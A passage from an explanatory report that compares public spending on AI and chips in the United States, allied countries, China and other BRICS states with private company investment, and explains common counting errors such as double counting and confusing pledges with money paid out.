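- *Loans*: the state expects its money back, so the loan costs taxpayers much less than its face value. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $20 billion to support lending under a limit of $200 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).
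- *Tax relief*: the state collects less tax. AI budgets usually leave this out.
- *Public computing*: supercomputers that the state provides for researchers.
- *Purchases*: the state pays for a model or service, like any other customer.
- *Announced private spending*: the state pays nothing. In January 2025 President Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

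Announced private spending is not state investment, even if a president announces it at the White House.

### Four ways to get the total wrong

A common error is to add a multi-year pledge to an annual budget. Canada's 2024 pledge of C$2 billion for AI computing covers five years, so only about C$400 million of it is comparable to a yearly American figure.

Announced funding also differs from money paid out. In the United States, the president requests money, Congress appropriates it, and an agency awards it and then pays it out, often years later. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress appropriated $39 billion to support chip factories and related plants. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion by July 2026 but had paid out only $13.1 billion by April, about a third of the appropriation.

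Congress can provide more or less than a president requests. For fiscal 2026, it gave five research agencies more than Trump had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

Labels can also mislead, because governments and journalists count chips, drones and general digital projects as AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy" in fiscal 2026, but $9.4 billion of this was for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). CHIPS Act money has gone to a magnet factory in North Carolina. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists federal deals with "four chip companies", but two of these, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, are trying to build fusion power plants.

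Finally, people who add the US government's equity investments to its CHIPS Act spending count up to $8.9 billion twice, because the government bought its stake in the chipmaker Intel with CHIPS Act money.

### Federal research

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) has the best official US figures for AI research. Dedicated AI programmes and AI work within other programmes together total about $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024 and $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025. (The American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.) For fiscal 2026 Trump requested just over $2.8 billion, a cut of about a third. Actual spending was probably higher, given Congress's decisions on research budgets that year.

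The National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency, was the largest funder in 2025, with about $1.3 billion, mostly for AI work inside broader medical programmes. The National Science Foundation had about $890 million, the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA together had about $850 million, and the Energy Department, excluding its nuclear weapons arm, had about $560 million.

The government describes this research as complementing industry's. That description fits its scale, since $4.2 billion is about two days of the four companies' capital spending. The money is enough for scientists to do a lot of work on questions companies neglect, such as how to test a model or make it run on less power, but not enough to train a frontier model and pay for everything else.

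CAISI, the testing centre housed in the standards agency NIST, has a budget of $11 million, which is what the four companies spend about every eight minutes. NIST plans to raise the centre's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027.

### The Genesis Mission and public computing

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that more than 15 agencies are contributing and that the Energy Department has selected 278 projects. Scientists are to look for the causes of childhood cancer, predict strain on the power grid, search 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft, and design nuclear weapon parts faster.

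Some of these projects will train specialised models, and others will use frontier AI that companies have already built. None of the announced challenges is to train a general-purpose model that could compete with Claude or GPT.

The $5 billion is hard to compare with other investments because the White House gave no period for it, and the agencies' contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as money. Not all of it is new. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), roughly the first $614 million in awards and planned awards came mostly from the Energy Department's regular appropriations, and some of it went to work that the department was already funding.

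The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes a similar shift. It requests $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had no budget in 2026. The money would pay for several AI supercomputers, but the same budget would cut the department's Office of Science by 13% to $7.1 billion, as FedScoop reports. That cut is about $1.1 billion, so most of the new office's budget would in effect come from other science.

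Companies are helping to build the machines. A Department of Energy timeline (2026) includes Lux, a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. Nvidia has said Solstice will have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips. The plan is to share Solstice among many scientific projects, though it could probably train a strong general-purpose model if the government gave one team the whole machine for months.

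### Defence, intelligence and contracts with laboratories

In its fiscal 2027 request, the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". If Congress approves it, the money would go mostly to government-owned computing, including regional centres, a "strategic training core" and containers of chips that troops can move. The Pentagon argues that buying separate clusters of chips for each office has become inefficient and too expensive. It also requested $500 million for projects such as AI-written intelligence reports, and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

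The $46 billion covers several years, according to MeriTalk. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports $4.2 billion for the same programme in the Pentagon's procurement budget. This is presumably part of the $46 billion, so adding the two would be another double count.

So far the programme has no money. The White House wanted to fund it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In early December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this probably would not work, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Vought is looking for other ways to fund it.

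The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's reconciliation requests into the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Most of that appears to be for munitions and missile defence, which leaves little room for data centres. A stopgap law mostly keeps government spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the Senate has passed none of the twelve regular spending bills and that Democrats take control of Congress in January.

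The right figure for the Sovereign AI Infrastructure programme is therefore zero for now. Even $46 billion would equal only a little over three weeks of the four companies' capital spending, but it would still matter because it could give the government its own place to train large models.

Intelligence spending on AI is mostly secret. The NSA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, take part in the federal programme that coordinates computing research, but they do not appear in its budget tables. The US government publishes only overall intelligence budgets, and for fiscal 2026 it requested about $115 billion. If agencies spent a tenth of that on AI, which would be a large share, the total would be about $11.5 billion.

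The Pentagon's known contracts with frontier laboratories are small by comparison. The four from 2025 allowed for payments of up to $800 million in total. Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. The companies were subsidising the government, presumably to keep it as a customer.

### Chip subsidies and the Intel stake

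The CHIPS Act supports AI indirectly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC received one of the largest awards for its factories in Arizona, which have begun making Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Other recipients make parts for cars and electrical equipment. The newest awards include $225 million for Bosch to make power semiconductors in California, and a $277 million award and $1.3 billion loan for USA Rare Earth's work in mining, metals and magnets.

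The Commerce Department has been less interested in the Act's research programmes. Congress appropriated $11 billion for them, but the department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion. It intends to rebuild some programmes, though GAO found no detailed plan or timetable for meeting the Act's requirements.

The Intel deal shows how easily a grant can look like a new investment. Kasanmascheff, in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, sets out the terms:

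1. The Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion and tied the payments to milestones, such as finishing a factory.
2. In August 2025 the Trump administration proposed exchanging the funding for shares. Intel agreed within four days.
3. Intel received $5.7 billion at once, without having to meet the remaining milestones.
4. Intel can receive up to $3.2 billion more for making secure chips for the government, also under the CHIPS Act.
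5. The government gets up to 9.9% of the company. Intel releases part of those shares only as it does the secure work, so by September 2026 the government held closer to 7%.

The government put in only money it had already promised, so Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) describes the stake as free. A shareholder lawsuit describes the negotiations as less friendly than the two sides did. According to Intel's notes of one call, a Commerce Department lawyer warned that there could be consequences if the board refused.

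Taxpayers have gained from the Intel deal, at least on paper. In October 2026 Mint valued the government's stake at roughly $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion. A rise in Intel's share price doesn't add chips to data centres, so it would be wrong to count the $41 billion as investment in AI.

The second Trump administration has made 43 deals to take shares, or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion in total. The largest is with Intel, and at least 16 are with companies in metals, minerals and natural resources. Some of the others are not final, including nine with quantum computing companies that Fortune (2026) describes as closer to outline terms than signed agreements.

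None of the deals Mint describes is with a frontier AI laboratory. That could change, since Washington has been considering a stake in OpenAI (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*).

### Land, power and taxes

The federal government also offers companies land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and power plants. Developers are supposed to pay for construction. They gain space, existing power connections and, they hope, faster permits.

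Some federal loans for power plants also support AI indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent a power company $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity, which will benefit its data centres.

Tax relief may be worth more than all of this. Chipmakers get a 35% tax credit on investment in American factories, according to Legis1, so a company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying plant can pay $3.5 billion less in tax.

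Under a different rule, data centre owners have been able since 2025 to deduct the full cost of servers from their taxable profits in the first year, instead of the roughly one-fifth allowed by the ordinary schedule. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers saves $21 billion in tax that year, instead of about $4 billion. It pays more tax in later years, when it has nothing left to deduct for those servers, so the rule works like an interest-free loan. On $300 billion of servers, the loan would be about $50 billion, several times what the government spends directly on AI. The rule covers most business equipment, though, so Congress did not write it as AI policy.

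### Public and private spending compared

The 2026 forecasts are $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The midpoint of the total is $730 billion. How many private dollars that makes for each public one depends on how generously public spending is defined. Each row of this table adds something to the row above:

| Public spending included | Total | Private dollars per public dollar |
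|---|---|---|
| AI research, fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion | about 175 |
| Plus the Pentagon's 2026 AI and autonomy request, without aerial and naval drones | $5.8 billion | about 125 |
| Plus those drones | $17.6 billion | about 40 |
| Plus the Genesis Mission and all CHIPS factory grants paid by April 2026 | $35.7 billion | about 20 |
| Plus the $46 billion request | $81.7 billion | about 9 |

The ratio of about 125 private dollars to 1 public dollar is the fairest of these, though it combines two fiscal years and probably counts some defence research twice. The lower ratios depend on the errors described above, and even making all four errors gives a ratio of 9 to 1.

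The private figure is worldwide and includes Amazon's delivery network and ordinary cloud computing. If only half were for AI in the United States, the ratio would be about 63 to 1. But the figure also leaves out all salaries and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's own spending. Adding a hypothetical $11.5 billion of secret intelligence spending to the public figure would lower the ratio from 125 to 1 to about 42 to 1. Counting the tax deferral on $300 billion of servers as a grant would lower it to about 13 to 1, but most of that money returns to the Treasury.

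These are ratios for AI in general. For training frontier models, the direct federal contribution is close to nothing.

### Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Britain set aside £2 billion for AI over about four years in its June 2025 spending review. Half was for public computing, and up to £500 million was for a unit to support British AI companies. Britain's best-known AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. It is valuable to universities but has about half a percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. When Trump visited in September 2025, the British government announced £31 billion of investment by American technology companies, more than fifteen times its own four-year AI budget.

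Canada's C$2 billion includes up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encourage companies to build data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing. In December 2024 the government promised the developer Cohere up to C$240 million to train models in a new Canadian data centre. This is the clearest case among the four of a state helping to pay for training general-purpose models, but C$240 million would not be enough for Cohere to train frontier models. The 2025 budget included C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from money the government had already set aside.

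Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, cites more than A$460 million in existing funding for AI and related projects, and gives the country's new AI safety institute about A$30 million. Amazon announced in June 2025 that it would invest A$20 billion in Australian data centres.

In 2025, New Zealand promised up to NZ$70 million for AI research over seven years, or about NZ$10 million a year. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon got more attention that September when he celebrated a NZ$7.5 billion investment by Amazon, which the company had first announced in 2021.

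### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea spend more public money on AI and chips than the four smaller Five Eyes members do. In November 2024 Japan's government promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion at the time) for AI and chips by fiscal 2030, including around ¥4 trillion in financial support such as investments and loan guarantees. Much of the money is for chip factories, especially those of Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make advanced chips in Hokkaido.

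Since 2024, a smaller Japanese programme, GENIAC, has subsidised the computing that companies and universities need to train their own models. The programme is intended to produce Japanese models, but at least one, Rakuten's, is based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

South Korea's government is the most directly involved of the group. It proposed an AI budget of 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026, three times the previous year's. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build Korean general-purpose models and gave them chips, data and help with hiring. The target was 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. Officials assess the teams regularly and eliminate the weakest. In January 2026 they dropped the internet company Naver's team, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

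South Korea's headline figures include more than state spending on AI. The 150 trillion won National Growth Fund covers five years, raises half its money from private investors, and also supports batteries and biotechnology. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, but only about 50,000 were for the government's own projects, and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai were to buy the rest.

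| Country | What public money mainly buys | Support for training general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Research, scientific computing, access to companies' models | None known at the frontier |
| United Kingdom | Research computing and testing | Limited, through shared computers |
| Canada | Computing for researchers and companies | Yes, at Cohere |
| Australia | Research, adoption and testing | None known |
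| New Zealand | Research | None known |
| Japan | Chip factories and computing | Yes, through GENIAC |
| South Korea | Chips, computing and models | Yes, through a national competition |

Governments pay for training AI models mainly where private investment has not produced a frontier laboratory. The US government has less reason to do so because American companies already spend more on it than any government would.

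### Whether "state-backed race" fits the American side

The term "state-backed race" is misleading about who pays for AI. If Congress eliminated the federal AI budget, universities would suffer badly, but Amazon and Google would keep building data centres.

The companies do depend on the state for things they can't buy, such as permits and export licences. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity, not because it was short of money. When buildings and electricity are the main constraints, a quick permit can help more than a grant. Nvidia needs licences to sell its best chips in much of the world, and a laboratory can lose its foreign customers overnight, as Anthropic did in June.

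US officials can also informally influence who runs a company, even if the government owns no shares in it. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after forcing him out. The company said that input from senior US officials had given the board confidence that his return posed no national security risk.

Supporters of closer state involvement can point to the profit on Intel and to the danger of relying on foreign factories. The Los Angeles Times objects that officials are poor at picking winners, and that backing one company disadvantages more promising rivals. That objection applies more to equity stakes than to research or shared computers, which many competitors can use. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tracks the stakes, told Mint that Washington has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer.

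"State-steered" would describe the American side better than "state-backed". The government influences where companies build, whom they may sell to and which models they may release, and it sometimes uses that influence to slow them down. It would become a full backer if it bought a stake in OpenAI, built the Pentagon's training centre, or rescued a laboratory that could not pay for its data centres. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark within hours, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

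## What the BRICS states spend and what the comparison shows

China's central and local governments probably put more public money into AI than their American counterparts do. The Chinese governments mostly buy shares in companies, and until late 2026 very little of the money went to the laboratories that build China's best models. The other nine BRICS members spend far less at home, although the UAE has also put billions of dollars of state capital into American AI companies.

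### How a guidance fund works

Chinese officials channel much of their support through *government guidance funds*, which operate like venture capital firms but also have to serve industrial policy. The money usually travels like this:

1. A city, province or ministry sets up a partnership and puts in budget money, which comes from taxes and land sales. A government agency runs the fund and can veto investments.
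2. Outside partners add capital. Officials call it "social capital", but it often comes from state-owned companies and state banks.
3. The fund buys shares in companies or, more often, in other funds. Some of those are private, and some invest in yet more funds.
4. A company at the end of the chain gets cash in return for shares. Many funds have to invest locally, so it helps to be based in the right city.
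5. If the company does well, the fund can sell its shares and use the proceeds again.

In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang puts the capital committed to guidance funds over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). That figure covers every industry and counts money that was promised but not necessarily spent.

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, made the most thorough attempt to trace the money. They combined two commercial databases of investment deals with China's company registry, covering 2000 to 2023. Because 73% of the money went first to other funds, they followed the shareholdings through as many as four layers until they reached a company that made goods or provided services. They linked more than 90% of the money to such companies.

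They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital, of which $184 billion reached 9,623 AI companies. (The summary in Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* implies that 1.4 million AI companies shared the money. That is how many AI companies the researchers found in the registry, and most of them got nothing.)

The $184 billion is a generous count, because the researchers identified AI companies by searching business descriptions for keywords including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". A maker of warehouse robots would qualify. The average recipient got about $19 million, enough to start a company but far too little to train a frontier model. The total averages about $8 billion a year over 24 years. Investment has grown since 2015, and if the entire $184 billion had come after that, the average would be about $20 billion a year.

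Government funds backed weaker companies than private investors did. Before investment, privately backed companies had produced three times as much software as government-backed ones. Government-backed companies then increased their output by around 500%, growing faster than privately backed ones, though fast growth is easier from a low base. The government invested first in about 71% of the companies that received both kinds of money. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, so they seem to have treated direct selection as a sign of official approval.

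Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the returns justified the cost, and they warn that funds which give officials this much discretion invite corruption.

Private investors have since become scarce. Government-led funds and state-owned enterprises supplied 78% of the capital that outside partners put into Chinese investment funds in 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*. Wang puts the share at 82% for 2024. Foreign investors had been retreating for years, partly because of American restrictions.

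Critics of the funds note that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years. Wang replies that Beijing built its solar and electric car industries in much the same way, by financing far more companies than could survive. That reply is fair for cars but less clearly applies to frontier models, because one laboratory with 100,000 chips can do things that a hundred laboratories with 1,000 chips each cannot.

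### China's current programmes

Several national funds now support AI or the chips it needs:

- *The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund*, or "Big Fund", buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. It has had three phases, of 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan. The last, from 2024, was worth about $47.5 billion and has a registered life of 15 years.
- *The National AI Industry Investment Fund* started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It backs young companies across the industry, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars.
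- *A national venture capital guidance fund* of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) followed within a year. AI is one of several sectors it covers, alongside quantum technology and medicines.
- *A policy-bank instrument* of 500 billion yuan ($70 billion) also includes AI among its sectors. Caixin Global (2025) reported that it might draw in up to 5 trillion yuan of investment, so the same programme can appear in the press at either size.

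According to Huanqiu's *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立* (2025), the third phase of the Big Fund was one of the two founding investors in the national AI fund, so adding the two funds together counts some money twice.

Chinese cities also fund AI. Shenzhen has a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Other cities issue *computing vouchers*, which pay part of a company's bill for renting processors. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan for computing and another 400 million for models and training data, about $140 million in total. This helps start-ups, but the total is very small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

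Chinese state bodies also build data centres. By mid-2024, they and private companies had built or announced more than 250 for AI, according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). Building a centre is harder than announcing one, as Inner Mongolia's mostly unspent budget illustrates.

*China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in June 2026 that agencies were drafting a plan for a national network of computing hubs. Trivium China (2026) was unimpressed because officials had already given the two trillion yuan figure in January 2025, as a projection of total investment over five years. That comes to about $60 billion a year, and nobody has said how much of it the state would pay.

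In late 2025 Chinese authorities ordered data centres that had received any state funds to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects, according to Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*. Local governments increasingly subsidise these centres' electricity bills, which partly offsets the cost of running less efficient chips. A yuan of subsidy therefore buys less computing than a yuan spent on Nvidia chips abroad.

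No reliable total exists for what the Chinese state spends on AI. The funds above suggest at least $10 billion a year. At the high end, Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that the government would supply up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of that year's AI capital spending. Much of the difference probably comes from how analysts treat state-owned companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which build data centres but also sell services for profit.

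### How much reaches the leading laboratories

Alibaba finances its Qwen models mainly from its own business. It invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, mostly in cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Moonshot's named backers are Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has received more state help. In March 2025, investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in a total of 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million).

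DeepSeek is the most interesting case because its finances changed so quickly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it out of his hedge fund until mid-2026. Then it raised money twice:

| | First round, mid-2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Over 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| From the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

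The shares and the second amount come from Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. These figures imply that state investors put in about 29.5 billion yuan ($4.4 billion). Nearly all of it arrived in October, from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

DeepSeek is partially state-owned, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says, but the state's stake is small. DeepSeek has not published the terms of its second funding round, but registry records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the round's investors together hold 17.3% of the company. If state investors hold 27% of that stake, they own a little under 5% of DeepSeek.

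However, an investor's influence may not match the size of its stake. In the first round, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and gave up their votes. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights although it bought only about 0.3% of the company, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026). Beijing hardly needs shares to influence a Chinese company, so perhaps Liang made the exception as a courtesy because he could not refuse.

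Besides money, state investors can offer access to computing power, data and industrial partners, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told China Daily. They may also replace foreign investors whom Beijing no longer wants. In April 2026 the authorities reportedly began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American money, according to the Indonesian article *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026).

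Most of the money raised by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax is still private. The four companies raised about 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, twenty times as much as in all of 2025, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. DeepSeek's October round brings the total to roughly 285 billion yuan. The identifiable state money in DeepSeek is about a tenth of that total, but the state's full share is higher because state investors also hold stakes in the other three companies.

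Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) predicted in September that even more aggressive state investment would stay focused on chips rather than frontier laboratories. DeepSeek's funding round the following month is a partial counterexample, because state-owned companies invested in it. But it could be a one-off, since many private investors also wanted shares and the state-owned companies may simply have expected to make money.

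Even with all this, Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

### Emirati capital at home and in America

The UAE's most important AI investor is MGX, which the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, who also chairs G42. People close to MGX have said it could manage $100 billion within a few years, but MGX does not publish accounts showing how much it has invested.

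MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It is also one of the four original funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, and reportedly committed about $7 billion to it. In 2025 it joined BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion.

The largest known contribution to frontier training by a BRICS state other than China goes to American laboratories. Whether this money counts toward the BRICS total or the US total depends on whether a table sorts spending by who pays or by whose models improve. Gulf states outside BRICS also invest in American laboratories. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and the Saudi state company Humain has invested in xAI.

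Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei conceded that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but said it was hard to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted to accept financial stakes that gave the investors no control. Such investors couldn't vote on company decisions, but they could still decline to invest in the next round. An American laboratory that needs tens of billions of dollars every year therefore has reason to care what its richest investors think.

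The UAE's main domestic project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to grow to five gigawatts. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. A gigawatt of AI computing usually costs $40–50 billion, most of it for chips. The partners have not said how they are splitting the cost, so the amount of state money is unknown.

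Abu Dhabi set aside 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027 to build AI into its public services. This is public spending on using AI, not on training frontier models. In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. That would average $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output. The total presumably includes private deals and investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway.

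### India, and what a rupee buys

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. The largest part, 45.6 billion rupees, pays for computing. The government signs up private data centres, which own most of the processors, and covers part of the rent for start-ups and researchers. It originally aimed for 10,000 processors but had arranged access to about 38,000 by late 2025, at an average price of less than a dollar an hour.

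The mission also supports Indian models. The start-up Sarvam AI received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s, and in February 2026 it presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. They handle Indian languages well but are far behind frontier models.

Spending has lagged far behind the pledge. The government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission in the 2025–26 financial year, then cut the estimate to 8 billion, and allotted 10 billion for 2026–27. Together with less than 2 billion for the first year, the first three years account for about a fifth of the five-year budget. American companies have promised much more. In October 2025, Google alone announced a $15 billion investment over five years in a data-centre hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh.

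How large the mission looks also depends on the conversion into dollars:

1. The full budget is 20.7 billion rupees a year.
2. At the exchange rate when the cabinet approved it, about 83 rupees to the dollar, that is $250 million a year.
3. Prices in India are lower. About 20 rupees buy there what a dollar buys in the United States, so at purchasing power parity the budget is worth a little over $1 billion a year.
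4. Neither figure is quite right. Nvidia charges Indian buyers world prices, so the computing budget (9.1 billion rupees a year) should be converted at the exchange rate, which gives $110 million. The other 11.6 billion pays mostly for people and services in India, and is worth about $580 million at purchasing power parity.
5. Together they come to about $690 million a year.

The result is nearly three times the simple conversion, but it is too high for the early years because India has spent so little of the money. Compute budgets also pay for some local electricity and staff, which would raise the result slightly.

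Rhodium Group estimates that China's total AI capital spending is 15–20% of the American level. Converting all of it at purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates would roughly double that to 30–40%, but the right adjustment is much smaller because chips, the main expense, are no cheaper in China.

A more basic mistake is to confuse Singapore dollars with US dollars. The $67 billion in the headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) is in Singapore dollars, or about US$52 billion.

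### Brazil, Russia and the smaller programmes

Brazil's 2024 AI plan has a budget of 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) through 2028. More than half is loans to companies, and about a billion reais is supposed to come from the private sector. The largest share, nearly 14 billion reais, is for helping businesses use AI. The government also wants one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, which would help Brazilian science but would not by itself produce a frontier laboratory.

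Russia budgeted 24.6 billion roubles for its federal AI project from 2021 to 2024, roughly $80 million a year. The work has since continued within a much wider programme called Data Economy. The budget leaves out the most important state money, which is spent through Sber, the bank that developed Russia's best-known chatbot, GigaChat. The state holds just over half of Sber's shares, and the bank can train models without federal budget funding. Sanctions also make restricted chips more expensive, since Russian buyers have to pay middlemen for them.

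The remaining five members have not published figures that would support a yearly comparison:

- *Indonesia* has considered an AI fund under Danantara, its new sovereign wealth fund. Two Indonesian companies, Indosat and GoTo, developed the country's best-known model by adapting foreign open-weight ones.
- *Egypt* has a strategy for 2025 to 2030 with targets for training 30,000 specialists and supporting more than 250 AI companies.
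- *Ethiopia* has had a state AI institute since 2020, which works on Ethiopian languages, among other things.
- *South Africa* depends mostly on private money. Cassava Technologies is installing Nvidia chips there as part of a plan for several African countries. Its investors include Google and the US government's development finance agency, so American public money supports AI in a BRICS country too.
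- *Iran* has announced a national AI platform. It has had several exchange rates at once, so any figure in dollars depends heavily on which one the writer picked.

### Both groups in one table

Amounts are at market exchange rates. Pledges are divided evenly over their periods, which usually overstates spending in the early years. Adding the rows together would count some money more than once.

| Country | Programme | Period | Dollars a year | Type of money | Funds frontier training? | Quality of source |
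|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal AI research | Fiscal 2025 | 4.2 billion | Research grants and contracts | No | Good: official, by agency |
| United States | CHIPS Act factory grants | August 2022 – April 2026 | 3.5 billion | Grants paid out | Indirectly, through chips | Good: audited |
| United Kingdom | Spending review | About 4 years | 0.7 billion | Computing, company support | Very little | Fair: official pledge |
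| Canada | AI computing | 5 years from 2024 | 0.3 billion | Computing, grants | Cohere, below the frontier | Fair: official pledge |
| Australia | National AI Plan | Unclear | 0.3 billion in total | Mixed | None known | Weak: mixed projects |
| New Zealand | AI research | 7 years from 2025 | 6 million | Research | No | Fair: official pledge |
| Japan | AI and chips | To fiscal 2030 | 9 billion | Grants, investments, guarantees | Mostly chips, some models | Fair: official pledge |
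| South Korea | AI budget | 2026 | 7 billion | Chips, data, grants | Models just below the frontier | Fair: budget proposal |
| China | Guidance funds in AI companies | 2000–2023 | 8 billion, and up to 20 billion since 2015 | Shares | Hardly at all | Fair: careful study, broad definition |
| China | Big Fund, third phase | 15 years from 2024 | 3 billion | Shares | Indirectly, through chips | Fair: registered capital |
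| China | National AI fund | From 2025, if spread over 10 years | 0.8 billion | Shares | A little, at DeepSeek | Fair: registered capital |
| China | State investors in DeepSeek | 2026 | 4.4 billion | Shares | Yes | Weak: leaked amounts, partly matched by registry |
| UAE | Abu Dhabi's digital strategy | 2025–2027 | 1.2 billion | Public services | No | Fair: official pledge |
| UAE | MGX | Since 2024 | Unpublished | Shares | Yes, in American companies | Weak: deal reports |
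| India | IndiaAI Mission | 5 years from 2024 | 0.25 billion pledged, 0.1 billion in 2025–26 | Computing subsidies, grants | Models below the frontier | Good: budget papers |
| Brazil | AI plan | 2024–2028 | 0.8 billion | More than half loans | No | Fair: official plan |
| Russia | Federal AI project | 2021–2024 | 0.08 billion | Grants, research | No (Sber is separate) | Fair: official budget |
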